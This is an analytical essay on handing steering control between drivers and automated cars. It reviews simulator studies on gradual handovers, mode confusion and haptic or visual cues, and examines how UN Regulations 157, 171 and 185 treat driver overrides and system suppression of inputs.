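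In a double lane change, a constant half share of control reduced the total error by 10.64% compared with a sudden switch. The adaptive function had the lowest error. Shehmar and colleagues report a further reduction of 14.44%, but don't make clear whether they compared it with the sudden switch or the constant half share. In a single lane change, the adaptive function also roughly halved the range of steering input for the model of one participant.

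These gains are weak evidence for the second premise. The driver models came from alert people who were already driving, so the simulated drivers had none of the unsteadiness that a gradual transfer is supposed to reduce. The simulation also scaled the driver's concern for the path with α, whereas software in a real car can change only its own weights. Finally, the total error mostly measures departures from the reference path, which favors a rule that keeps the automation steering along that path.

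### Leftover guidance compared with a clean switch

In Van Dintel's experiment, thirty drivers aged 22 to 62 sat in a moving-base simulator and played Angry Birds on a touchscreen while travelling at 100 km/h on a straight three-lane motorway. Every one and a half to two minutes, a stationary vehicle appeared in their lane, and they had either 5 or 7 seconds to take over, move to the left lane and pass it. Each driver did ten takeovers with an instantaneous handover and ten with a haptic one.

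In both conditions, the driver could take over by steering with more than 2 Nm, pressing the brake past 10% of its range or pressing a button. The instantaneous handover switched off all automated control at once. With the haptic handover, steering or braking ended the speed control but left weaker steering guidance on the wheel. This guidance followed the lane centre, helped with lane changes and stayed on until the driver switched it off or resumed automated driving. The experiment therefore tested whether leftover guidance helps, not whether it helps to fade out control over a set time.

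| Measure | Haptic compared with instantaneous handover |
|---|---|
| Variation around each driver's own average path | Smaller |
| Minimum time to collision | Longer |
| Peak sideways acceleration | Lower |
| Gap to the stationary vehicle when passing it | Smaller |
| Takeover time | No significant overall difference |
| Steering reversals | No overall difference: more with the 5-second budget, fewer with 7 |
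| Rated usefulness and satisfaction | No significant difference |

The first three rows favour the haptic handover. Drivers cleared the path of the stationary vehicle earlier and less sharply. Each driver's path also varied less around their own average, but this is less impressive because the controller guided every lane change along the same four-second curve. The measurement also stopped as the car passed the obstacle, so it doesn't show whether drivers settled sooner over the following 15 or 40 seconds.

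The smaller gap is a real drawback, which Van Dintel attributes to the fixed curve. With a 5-second time budget, drivers first acted after about 2 seconds, leaving 3 seconds for a lane change that the controller was set to spread over 4. Driver and controller also applied more opposing torque with the shorter budget, as expected if the drivers wanted to turn more sharply. But the gap was also smaller with the 7-second budget, when the 4-second curve would just have fitted, so the timing is probably only part of the explanation.

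Drivers hit the stationary vehicle four times with the instantaneous handover and once with the haptic one. This difference is weak evidence about the guidance, because in all five cases the driver failed to react in time, and the two systems behaved identically until the driver reacted. The analysis replaced each of these cases with the driver's average from their other takeovers. A logging error also gave drivers 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the 150 longer takeovers with the instantaneous handover, so van Dintel moved those to the 5-second group.

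Kondo, Wada and Sonoda (2019), whose results van Dintel summarises, came closer to testing a fade. In their study, the guidance weakened linearly after the driver began to steer. The car held its lane position better than when the automation switched off at the moment of the request, but not significantly better than with an ordinary handover, in which the automation keeps steering until the driver acts. Most of the benefit may therefore come from not switching the automation off too early.

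### Whether drivers can tell how much control they have

Maggi and colleagues tested the third premise more directly, with sixteen drivers in a portable simulator at the University of Leeds. They collaborated with Nexteer Automotive, a supplier of steering systems. Each drive began with five minutes of automated driving, during which participants searched for arrows on a laptop. In some drives, a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In others, they took over unprompted after completing 280 searches. Drivers initiated these unprompted transfers, but on the researchers' schedule rather than in response to something on the road.

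The driver requested control by putting her hands on the wheel and pressing a button. There was no time limit, and adaptive cruise control kept managing the speed, so only the steering changed hands. It did so in steps, under one of four strategies:

- **Immediate.** The driver steered without help.
- **Delayed.** Strong lane keeping stayed on for 2, 7 or 15 seconds and then stopped.
- **Delayed-assisted.** The same strong lane keeping gave way to a force on the wheel that resisted a lane change when another vehicle was in the blind spot.
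- **Assisted.** Milder help against leaving the lane lasted for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, followed by the same blind-spot force.

After that first stage, a message told the driver to change lanes, sometimes with a vehicle in the blind spot. She then had full control of the steering for 15 seconds.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much steering authority they had felt before the lane change. Their ratings averaged 5.1 and did not differ significantly between the four strategies. They thought they had most of the control even when strong lane keeping was doing much of the steering. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a small difference, but drivers who could judge their share of the control should have noticed the large difference between no help and strong lane keeping.

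Maggi and colleagues argue that drivers' steering reflected their share of control even though their ratings did not, because their steering changed with the guidance. With strong lane keeping, drivers who had initiated the transfer applied about 46% more steering torque than those the car had asked to take over. With mild help or none, the two groups of drives barely differed. This shows that people behaved differently, but not that they sensed their share correctly. The researchers themselves suggest that drivers may have assumed that whoever started the transfer was in charge of the steering. A driver who assumes this would relax after a takeover request, just when the automation is preparing to stop.

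Who initiated the transfer also affected other results. Drivers took 9.5 seconds on average to request control when they initiated the transfer and 5.0 seconds when the automation did. When drivers initiated it, they also held the wheel 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button, which suggests that they wanted to prepare, and they rated the drives as slightly more demanding. Drivers seemed to look at the road ahead more often under strong lane keeping, but the difference was not significant. The differences in comfort and in lane keeping during the final 15 seconds were not significant either, and the questionnaires on trust and acceptance were inconclusive.

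A longer first stage had the clearest benefit. Drivers crashed into the blind-spot vehicle half as often when the stage lasted 15 seconds as when it lasted 2 seconds. However, this result combines all four strategies, including the one without any help, so drivers may have benefited from the 15 seconds at the wheel rather than the guidance. The simulator also restricted their view to the side, which made the blind-spot vehicle harder to avoid than it would be on a road.

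Maggi and colleagues conclude that drivers benefited overall from more gradual handovers, but their results support the narrower claim that drivers need time before a demanding manoeuvre. They also advise against strong guidance when the driver initiates the transfer because, they argue, it harmed performance and comfort. The extra steering effort supports that advice, but the comfort ratings do not.

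### Who is in charge during a fade

When control is only partly transferred, the driver can misjudge who is steering. Suppose she takes hold of the wheel at the roadworks while the automation is still doing most of the steering, and the car stays between the cones. She may conclude that she is steering well, or that the automation is still on and she need not steer at all. Either mistake leaves her unprepared for when the automation stops steering. A sudden switch is rougher, but if she does nothing, the car soon starts to drift and she realizes that she has to steer.

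The Leeds ratings give this objection some support. Maggi and colleagues also report that when the automation initiated the transfer and used the delayed strategy, half the participants later varied more in lane position. They suspect these drivers had thought the automation was in charge and then struggled when it stopped controlling the car. That is plausible, but chance alone would also produce this result in about eight of sixteen people.

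Defenders of gradually reducing the steering torque can reply that responsibility and assistance do not have to change together. The car can signal at a definite moment that the automation is off, after which the driver is in charge and the remaining torque is only a driving aid. The designer can also make that torque too weak to hold the lane by itself, so that a passive driver would notice the car drifting while she still had some help to correct it.

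This answers the legal question better than the practical one. On a straight road, even weak guidance may keep the car in its lane, so the drift that should alert her might not appear until the next bend. A signal that the automation is off helps only if she notices it while trying to understand the traffic. The reply is more convincing for a short, weak fade than for the strong lane keeping in the Leeds experiment, but neither that experiment nor van Dintel's tested such a fade.

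### From automation to driver assistance

United Nations Regulation 157, in its 2023 version, makes a similar separation. When the automated lane-keeping system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to any function that continuously steers or controls the speed, such as ordinary lane centring. A driver who leaves Level 3 therefore cannot end up in Level 2 without choosing it.

The same paragraph allows a corrective steering function to remain active after the automation is switched off, to accustom the driver to steering "by gradually reducing lateral support". It does not specify how long this support lasts. The car must also show the driver that the automation is off, so the support fades after the driver has become responsible. Emergency braking, stability control and emergency steering must stay available throughout.

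Both experiments with human drivers used arrangements that this rule would probably forbid. In Van Dintel's experiment, the guidance stayed on indefinitely after the takeover, and in the Leeds experiment, the cars' adaptive cruise control stayed on. The rule permits a fade like the one Kondo and colleagues tested, but that fade had no significant advantage over an ordinary handover.

Because the ban stops the car from dropping to Level 2, a driver who takes over on a motorway has to steer and control the speed at the same moment, when she is least steady, even if her car has a good Level 2 system that could help with both. Dropping to Level 2 would give her less to do, but the car would go on steering and keeping its distance almost exactly as before, and she might pick up her phone again.

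Germany and the United Kingdom wanted the new United Nations rules on automated driving to let a vehicle switch from automated driving to driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists their proposal of 3 December 2025 to permit "fallback to ADAS assisted driving" (ADAS means advanced driver assistance systems). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group that drafted the rules included these transitions in its May 2026 list of future work, among the existing items that needed amendment or improvement. This suggests that the group postponed the question.

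GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the committee responsible for the global technical regulation agreed to continue the follow-up work after the June vote on the new rules. The older ban could also change, since GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists Regulation 157 among the rules that have been or are being amended, partly to clarify how they interact with automated driving features.

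## Making each side's intentions clear to the other

During a gradual transfer, a driver can mistake the automation's steering for her own because nothing she sees or feels separates the two. Transparency is the degree to which she can tell them apart and anticipate what comes next. It depends on whether she can tell:

- who is in control of the steering and the speed now
- what the automation will do next
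- why it will do that
- how close it is to the limits of what it can handle.

The automation's "intention" here means the path and speed that its software has planned for the next few seconds. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues say that a driver and car can cooperate only if the intents and abilities of both are predictable and traceable.

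A car can make one aspect of its automation clear to the driver but not the others. As it nears roadworks, a lit symbol may correctly show that the automation is steering, but the driver may still not know that the car is about to brake, that the reason is a misread speed sign, or that the lane markings are almost too faint for the car to follow.

### What the automation needs to know about the driver

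The automation needs the same kinds of information about the driver: whether she thinks she is driving, what she is about to do, why, and whether she is fit to do it. It can infer some of this from her steering and gaze, but she can also state her plan. *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019) describes Conduct-by-Wire, a concept in which the driver regularly picks manoeuvres from an interface and the car carries them out. Choosing "change to the left lane" is much clearer than pushing on the wheel. However, such a menu is unlikely to include small adjustments, such as moving half a metre further from a lorry.

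The driver also needs to know whether the automation has interpreted her input correctly. Suppose she signals right because her exit is a kilometre ahead. A beep would confirm only that the car has registered the signal. If the display shows a path into the right-hand lane and straight on past the exit, she can see that the software has misinterpreted her, and at 130 km/h she has nearly 28 seconds to correct it. If she grabs the wheel to avoid a lorry, she has no time to read a display, so the most useful acknowledgement is for the wheel to stop resisting her.

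### Mode confusion

According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), mode confusion occurs when drivers are uncertain about the state of the automated system, such as whether the car is in manual or automated mode, or which automated mode is on. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024) adds that a driver confused about the mode is also confused about her own role, and *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) also links the mode to the driver's responsibilities. A driver who is sure of the mode but mistaken is in more danger than one who is uncertain, because she has no reason to check.

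A driver in a Level 2 car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control on might reach for her sunglasses and push the wheel with her forearm. If the lane centring has a low torque threshold, it treats the push as deliberate steering and switches off, while the cruise control stays on. A small green symbol disappears from the dashboard, but the driver is looking for her sunglasses and believes the car is still steering.

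Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide, with about 92 cm on each side. If it is travelling at 130 km/h and points 0.2 degrees away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at 13 cm per second and reaches the lane marking after about seven seconds. If the road enters a bend with a radius of one kilometre and the car goes straight on, it reaches the marking in 1.2 seconds. Drivers take on average more than twice that long to respond to a takeover request, and the driver in this example has not received one.

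She has little evidence of her mistake before then. The car still keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. On a straight road the lane centring applied hardly any torque, so she feels no difference when it stops. She would notice that the symbol has gone only if she looked at where it used to be.

UN Regulation 157 makes this sequence less likely in a Level 3 car. A brief knock to the wheel should not switch the system off, because the driver must be holding the wheel and her steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration. If the system does switch off without a takeover request, the car must sound a warning. The car must also stop controlling its speed, so it would begin to slow down if nobody pressed the accelerator. A designer could make a Level 2 car do the same by switching off the cruise control along with the lane centring. The driver would notice sooner, but she would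 then have to resume controlling both the steering and the speed.

A driver who believes that the automation is off when it is on will steer against it. In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, a driver might also confuse the two and read her messages when she is supposed to be supervising. Dogan and colleagues (2017), cited in Pandey's doctoral thesis *Buzz Buzz* (2021), found that drivers of Level 2 cars sometimes take up other activities as if they were at Level 3. Some may be confused about the mode, but others probably know the rules and ignore them.

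The car may be able to detect the confusion. *Driving Towards Inclusion* describes research that used older drivers' gaze to infer which mode they thought the car was in. If the automation is off and the driver's eyes move like a passenger's, the car could warn her that she is steering. The car would not need to distinguish confusion from distraction, since the same warning suits both.

### What each channel can carry

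A car can inform the driver through her hands, skin, ears or eyes. These channels differ in how much information they can convey and in whether it reaches a driver who is doing something else.

| Channel | What it can carry | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque on the wheel | The direction and strength of the automation's steering | At once | Works only with hands on the wheel |
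| Vibration of the seat or wheel | An alarm, a side, or one of a few learned patterns | At once for an alarm, longer for a pattern | Drivers confuse similar patterns |
| Sound | An alarm, or a reason in words | At once for a chime, seconds for a sentence | Speech competes with reading and conversation |
| Dashboard | All four kinds of information | When the driver looks at it | Takes her eyes off the road |
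| Head-up display, which projects symbols into the driver's view of the road | The same, in less detail | Quickly if she is looking ahead | Useless if she is looking at her phone |

Touch works well for simple alarms. In studies that Pandey reviews, Scott and Gray (2008) found that drivers responded significantly faster to a vibrating rear-end collision warning than to a visual one. Kozak and colleagues (2006) found that drowsy drivers reacted faster and drifted less far out of their lane when the lane-departure warning combined steering-wheel vibration with torque than when it was a head-up display or the sound of a rumble strip.

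Speech can give a reason, but it takes time. At 150 words a minute, the sentence "Roadworks ahead, lanes narrow, take the wheel" lasts 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 100 metres. Speech can also interfere with what the driver is doing, even if she isn't listening to anything else. According to psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks disturb each other less if they use different senses, but they still compete if both involve language. Someone reading messages may therefore miss part of a spoken explanation that would be clear to someone looking out of the window.

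The dashboard can convey the most information, but it is poor at attracting attention. In two studies in Pandey's review, purely visual takeover requests gave the worst results. Drivers also have to look away from the road to read a dashboard, and Altendorf and colleagues point out that a driver cannot look at the navigation system while checking her blind spot.

### Why torque gives no reason

At any moment, the torque on the wheel has only a direction and a size, and the size gives some idea of the urgency. With a virtual spring, the torque depends only on the spring's stiffness and how far the wheel is from the target angle, not on why the software chose that angle. A pull of 2 Nm to the left feels the same whether the software has detected debris on the right, has begun a lane change or has mistaken a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking. The driver should yield to the pull in the first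 case but resist it in the last.

If the automation can change its stiffness, the driver can't even tell from the strength of a pull how urgent the correction is. A pull of 2 Nm means that the steering wheel is 8 degrees from its target at a stiffness of 0.25 Nm per degree, but only 4 degrees at 0.5 Nm per degree. A stronger pull can therefore mean that the car is further off its planned course, or only that the software has stiffened the wheel.

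The wheel can convey the direction while another channel gives the reason, which the driver can check when she has time. This is simpler than adding a code to the torque, such as two short pulses before a lane change. The pulses would disturb the steering, and the driver would have to learn what they meant.

### Displays of plans, reasons and limits

The mixed results of Vreugdenhil's predicted-path display suggest that showing the driver the car's plan does not necessarily make cooperation easier. The display shows where the car is heading, which is of limited use to a driver who wants to go a different way.

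A display that explains the automation's reasons would have to show how it has interpreted the traffic. Krähling, Lages and colleagues propose such a display in *Human-Machine Cooperation in Highly Automated Driving*. In their main example, the car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, approaching a slower vehicle, while faster vehicles come up in the overtaking lane. A driver who sees only that her car is not overtaking may think it has failed to notice the gap. If the display marks the faster vehicles, she can see why the car is waiting. She can also spot mistakes, such as a motorcycle that appears in her mirror but not on the display.

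The proposal is a concept without test results, and its stated aim is to increase the driver's confidence in the automation. Confidence is the wrong measure of success if the automation is sometimes wrong. Walch and colleagues report an interview study in which airline pilots stressed the need for a transparent system status and for calibrated trust or distrust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. A good display should therefore make drivers trust the automation less when it is about to fail.

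Much of the evidence on trust does not test whether drivers would notice when a system has missed something. Sonoda and Wada (2017), whom Pandey cites, for example, gave drivers vibration cues about nearby vehicles during automated driving. Directional cues increased trust more than non-directional ones, which suggests that people trust a system more when they can tell what it has detected.

A vehicle can give drivers graded information about its limits. Lee and colleagues (2004), also in Pandey's review, compared warnings that grew stronger as the threat increased with warnings that began only at a fixed limit. Drivers trusted the graded warnings more. A display of the automation's uncertainty could work in the same way, with a bar that shortens as fog thickens or lane markings fade. However, the display would fail in the most dangerous case, when the sensors miss a stopped car completely,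 because the software would register no added uncertainty and the bar would stay at full length.

Extra information can also slow people down. Petermeijer and colleagues (2017) tested takeover requests from a vibrating seat and found that drivers touched the wheel and began to steer sooner when the vibration pattern was static than when it moved to indicate a direction. In a study by Stanley (2006), people reacted faster to a vibrating lane-departure warning than to the same vibration combined with a sound. Participants gave the combination the highest ratings for trust and urgency but found the vibration alone the least annoying.

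Yet direction helped in a study by Telpaz and colleagues (2017), where the seat indicated vehicles approaching from behind before the driver took over. When drivers then had to change lanes immediately, those who had received the cues reacted faster and more efficiently. They also checked their mirrors more systematically. The studies differ in several ways, but one explanation is that decoding a direction takes time, so directional cues help only if the driver needs to know the direction and receives it early enough. Pandey summarises all these experiments briefly, so differences in their methods may matter more than the summaries show.

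### Vibration cues for a driver who is busy

A driver playing a game learns little from a display because she is not looking at it. Pandey tested whether vibrations on the upper arm could keep the driver informed about the road without interrupting her. The cues used touch alone so that drivers would be less likely to mistake them for takeover requests, which usually combine several kinds of signal.

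In the first phase, fourteen students learned seven vibration patterns and then had to recognise them while playing the smartphone game Fruit Ninja. Pandey dropped the two patterns they recognised least often. The students recognised the other five about 86% of the time with the device chosen for the main experiment. Each of these five patterns then stood for an event ahead: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road.

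The main experiment used data from 134 students. They played the same game while a recorded drive ran on a screen, as if a Level 4 car were driving them. Half were trained and tested on the cue patterns for 15 minutes, then received a cue 25 seconds before each of the five events. The others memorised a list of the possible events but received no cues.

| Measure | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
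| Events identified correctly, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks up at the screen | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.40 | 9.36 |
| Mean game score | 120 | 109 |

Only the first two differences were significant. Participants with cues also disagreed, on average, that the vibrations were disruptive. So the cues conveyed what was ahead without measurably interfering with the game.

How much the participants understood is less certain. For those with cues, the screen went blank 20 seconds before each event, so they had to identify the event from the vibration. Those without cues could still see the road until a second before the car responded. The score therefore measures how well people remembered a code more than how well they understood the traffic. Pandey also asked participants what was on the road, what it meant and what would happen next. The cues gave a significant advantage in only five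 of the fifteen comparisons (three types of question for each of five events), though some of those rested on few answers.

The roadworks cue shows how much a cue's pattern matters. It was the only cue that did not significantly improve identification of its event. It resembled the cue for an animal, and some participants said they had confused the two. Pandey had noticed the similarity in the first phase but went ahead because of the pandemic.

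Pandey counts the drop in looks as a success, since participants could concentrate on the game. Over 16 minutes of driving, they looked about once every 26 seconds instead of every 7. Looking less often is harmless in a car that never needs its driver. At Level 3, however, the driver must also respond to evident vehicle failures, and the five-message code has no message for a burst tyre. Relying on the cues could leave the driver less prepared for anything the code doesn't cover.

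The experiment shows that vibration can inform a person busy with another task about a few expected events. It does not measure takeover quality, workload or trust in the automation, since no participant had to take over and the steering wheel on the desk was not connected. All the participants were aged 18 to 24, and other drivers might need longer to learn the patterns.

### What Regulation 157 requires the car to show

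The United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems is most detailed about showing who is in control. While the automation is active, the car must display a symbol, such as a steering wheel or vehicle marked "A" or "AUTO", and a signal near the driver's line of sight that is visible from the corner of the eye, such as a light on the steering wheel rim. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must change this signal, for example by making it flash or change colour, and add a picture of hands and a steering wheel.

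When the automation switches off, its status symbol must disappear and a sound must play. The sound is optional if the driver is responding to a takeover request that already included one. Without it, the driver may have to infer from the missing symbol that the handover is complete, just when fading steering support can make it hard to feel whether the driver or the car is steering.

| What the driver must be able to tell | What the car must show | What it may leave out |
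|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | Whether the automation is active, and when it switches off | Little |
| What the automation will do next | A lane change, an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre | The planned path, and ordinary braking and acceleration |
| Why | Any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation | The reason for a takeover request or a manoeuvre |
| How close it is to its limits | Nothing before a failure or a takeover request | The remaining margin |

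The regulation therefore covers who is in control, but covers what happens next only for special manoeuvres. It leaves the reasons and the remaining margin almost entirely to the manufacturer.

The car's data recorder must store the cause of each takeover request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. A manufacturer could show the driver this cause, because the regulation allows explanatory text beside the picture of the hands. A specific message such as "lane markings missing" would tell the driver what to look for, but "unplanned event" would not help much because it covers both fog and roadworks.

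The regulation also does little to ensure that the driver knows how the automation has interpreted her actions. If she deliberately operates the turn signal, the car must issue a takeover request, even if she only wanted the automation to change lanes. If the automation suppresses her input because it would cause a collision, the car must record the event but need not show it to her. She could turn the wheel, find that the car does not respond, and have no way to tell whether the automation suppressed her input or the car has a fault.

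The regulation requires the status signal to stay constant in regular operation, so the display can look the same a second before a takeover request as it did on a clear, empty road. One argument for this is that a Level 3 driver may look away, and a gauge she had to keep checking would make her a supervisor again. The advance notice that Canada and four other proposers requested for the newer rules in October 2026 would avoid that problem, since the car could alert her only when it was nearing its limits and a handover was becoming likely.

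## Overriding the system and correcting its errors

A driver who sees a lorry drifting towards her may grab the wheel and steer away without waiting for a takeover request. The car detects only the size and duration of the torque she applies, and its software has a few tenths of a second to follow her steering or resist it. It should follow if she has seen a danger that the sensors missed, and resist if she has just looked up from her phone and is steering into a car beside her.

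### Four cases behind the same push on the wheel

| Case | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Automation wrong, driver right | The software has lost track of the lorry, and she steers away from it | Yield at once |
| Automation right, driver wrong | Brake lights startle her, and she swerves towards a car in her blind spot | Hold the lane and brake |
| Both wrong | The automation follows old markings into a closed lane, and she swerves towards a van on the hard shoulder | Follow neither path, and brake |
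| Input unintended | Her forearm pushes the wheel as she reaches for her sunglasses | Ignore it |

A threshold of force and duration can filter out many unintended inputs, but it cannot separate correct deliberate inputs from mistaken ones. A frightened driver pulls just as hard towards an occupied lane as towards an empty one. Lowering the threshold therefore helps her if the lane is empty but endangers her if it is occupied, and raising it has the opposite effects. When the driver and the system are both wrong, the threshold only determines which of two bad paths the car follows, when it may need to brake instead.

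Suppose a driver steers left because a lorry on the right is drifting towards her car. The software cannot decide whether to accept her steering by checking whether the automation has made a mistake, because if it had detected the drift, it would probably be reacting already. But it can check whether she is holding the wheel, where she is looking, and whether the space she is steering into is clear. Sensors that have missed the lorry may still correctly show that the left lane is empty. A designer can therefore use a threshold to filter out accidental knocks to the wheel and a separate collision check to catch dangerous steering.

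### Steering and pedal inputs under Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, combines these two checks. It defines an override as an input that takes priority over the automation's steering or speed control while the system is still active, whereas deactivation switches the system off. If the driver is holding the wheel, a steering override normally leads straight to deactivation, so after she has steered away from the lorry, she is doing all the driving herself.

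The steering threshold must include a specified force and duration, and it must vary with conditions including the driver's attentiveness. The regulation does not set the values or specify whether the threshold should rise or fall as those conditions change. The obvious design lets an attentive driver override the system sooner or with less force. The manufacturer must explain its choice to the testing organisation that assesses the car.

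This works well for a driver who has been watching the lorry in her mirror, and for one who is looking down for her sunglasses. It works less well for the startled driver, who is staring at the brake lights when she swerves. That is enough for the car to classify her as attentive, so it may make its steering easier to override just when her judgement is worst.

If the driver brakes harder than the system, her braking must prevail. Gentler braking gets no priority, so she cannot weaken an emergency stop by resting her foot on the pedal. The regulation allows but does not require her use of the accelerator to override the system, provided the system still meets the other requirements, including a minimum following distance. The manufacturer can therefore let her speed up on an open road but block acceleration that would bring her too close to the car ahead.

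Suppose she stamps on the brake while both hands are still on her phone:

1. The car slows as hard as she is braking.
2. The automation keeps steering, because she is not holding the wheel.
3. Her input triggers a takeover request, provided it exceeds a threshold meant to exclude accidental contact.
4. If she takes hold of the wheel while still braking, the system switches off and she has both tasks.

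The off switch must prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off. The manufacturer can do this by putting the switch on the steering wheel or by having the car check that the driver is holding the wheel. These rules make it less likely that braking or an accidental press will leave nobody steering.

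Severe failures, such as a power supply failure, are an exception. In these cases, the manufacturer may use different strategies for override and deactivation, but it must declare them, and the testing organisation must assess whether they allow a safe transfer of control to the driver.

### When the car may ignore the driver

The introduction to Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it has detected that the input creates an imminent collision risk. The regulation defines such a risk as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.

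Suppose the driver is travelling at 130 km/h and steers into a lane where another car is ahead at a steady 90 km/h. The difference is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The gap needed to lose that speed at 5 m/s² is

11.1² ÷ (2 × 5) = 12.3 metres

The system may suppress the driver's steering if the other car is 10 metres ahead, but not if it is 80 metres ahead, because gentle braking will then be enough. The exception therefore leaves her free to make many poor decisions and applies only when little room remains to correct them.

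The car may also postpone deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the collision risk has gone. This prevents a startled driver from cancelling a stop that was about to succeed. But if the automation is braking for an object that does not exist, the delay may keep the driver from correcting the error promptly, while the traffic behind has to react to the braking.

Whether suppressing overrides does more good than harm depends on how often drivers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deliberate overrides would cause a collision. Software that recognises 90% of these and wrongly suppresses 2% of the other 900 would stop 90 dangerous overrides and block 18 safe ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 would cause a collision, the same software would stop 9 and block about 20 safe ones. These rates are invented, and a blocked override need not end in a crash, but a system that seems protective with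 poor drivers could obstruct good drivers more often than it helps them.

Sensor errors can also share a cause. One faulty sensor could report a false object in the next lane and miss a lorry on the other side, and the software would then suppress the manoeuvre the driver needs to avoid the lorry. Using separate sensors to plan the path and to check the driver's input would reduce this danger, although both might perform poorly in heavy rain.

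### The dispute over deactivation in the newer rules

The draft that became UN Regulation 185 also contained a provision on suppressing controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), China proposed an amendment to it on 24 June 2025. The vote on the rules took place exactly a year later.

A system can suppress a control by cancelling one dangerous input, as Regulation 157 permits, or by disabling the control for as long as the automation is driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment that would permit vehicles to disable their braking controls while an automated driving feature is active. The amendment belongs to a braking regulation with provisions for trailers and air lines, so it probably applies mainly to heavy vehicles. In a car whose driver must respond to evident failures, disabling the brake pedal would remove one of the driver's quickest ways to respond.

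A further disagreement concerns a driver who asks for control back. The five parties behind the October 2026 change requests, among them Canada and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), argued that the text of Regulation 185 could be misread as requiring the system to start a handover whenever the user requests one. Their proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would make the sequence conditional:

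1. The system responds to the request, but for a feature with a fallback user it starts the handover only if it can assess that she is available to drive.
2. It reduces its own control gradually as she takes over.
3. If this makes the car respond unsafely, the system may increase its control again, even to the point of taking back full control.
4. If the system ends the handover because she did not engage in time, it may resume driving instead of stopping the car, provided that she started the handover.
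5. It must promptly tell her that the handover has ended, and why.

The proposals would protect a driver who switches the automation off by mistake or while half asleep. She would also learn that the automation had taken back control, instead of feeling an unexplained force on the wheel.

The proposals are less reassuring when the automation is wrong. If the software has not detected a lorry, it can classify a driver's sharp swerve away from it as unsafe control, and the system might then increase its steering against the driver. The summaries do not explain how the system should distinguish unsafe driving from a justified emergency manoeuvre. The proposals would therefore need an exception for urgent steering, or a limit on how strongly the system may resist it.

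### Supervised systems: the driver always has priority

For Level 2, the version of the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) gives the driver stronger authority. It defines an override as a *temporary* intervention. The two regulations treat her inputs differently:

| Driver's input | Level 3, Regulation 157 | Level 2, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Prevails above a threshold that varies with attentiveness, and normally switches the system off | Prevails, and may not require more than 50 newtons of effort; the system may stay active |
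| Braking harder than the system | Prevails and triggers a takeover request | Prevails, and speed control returns only after a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerating harder than the system | May prevail within limits, and triggers a takeover request | Prevails, and speed control then resumes |
| Input that would cause an imminent collision | The system may reduce or suppress it | The override rules contain no such exception |

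The 50 newtons are a maximum, and a manufacturer can set the threshold far lower. On a wheel with a radius of 20 cm, this force corresponds to 10 Nm, five times the torque required for a takeover in van Dintel's simulator. If a car used the full allowance, a driver who needed to correct it quickly would have to pull hard.

Regulation 171 allows, but does not require, the system to accommodate a driver's minor steering corrections, such as moving round a pothole, and then continue. If lane centring yields briefly and resumes by itself, a driver who knocks the wheel by accident won't be left believing that the car is steering when it is not.

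Letting the automation resume by itself after an override is easier to justify at Level 2 than at Level 3. A Level 2 driver is responsible before, during and after the override, so only the assistance changes. At Level 3, an automatic return could relieve the driver of the driving task without her asking.

### How quickly an error has to be corrected

A right to override the system is useful only if the driver has time to use it. Regulation 171 requires the system's actions, including those caused by failures, to remain controllable, and the design has to allow for the driver's reaction time. To achieve this, the manufacturer can limit the steering output, move the car within its lane or use driver monitoring.

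The limits for ordinary lane keeping show how little time a driver could have to correct an error. For cars, the manufacturer may normally specify a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and the system may increase it by no more than 5 m/s² per second, averaged over half a second. Suppose a car is in the middle of a straight lane with 92 cm free on either side. If a misread marking made it swerve at those limits, it would reach the lane marking in about 1.1 seconds.

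If the driver could instantly reverse the sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² in the other direction, the result would depend on when she did so:

| Correction begins after | Position at that moment | Furthest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 cm from the middle | 17 cm |
| 1.0 s | 78 cm from the middle | about 1.5 m |

In the second row, the car is still in its lane when the driver corrects it, but its sideways speed carries it about 60 cm over the marking. An extra half-second of delay can turn a barely noticeable wobble into a possible collision. Real corrections would take more room, because no driver can reverse the acceleration instantly. But a well-designed system might detect the fault or limit its steering before the swerve became so severe.

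Driver monitoring is far slower than this. Above 10 km/h, a driver may look away for up to 5 seconds before the system must first ask her to look at the road. The system must intensify the request within another 3 seconds. If she still does not respond, it must tell her to take direct control within 5 seconds of intensifying the request, and begin to stop the car within 10 seconds of intensifying it. Manufacturers can make the system act sooner, but at these limits the stop begins after 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h would cover 650 metres. Monitoring can therefore discourage long lapses of attention, but it cannot ensure that a driver is looking when a sudden steering error begins.

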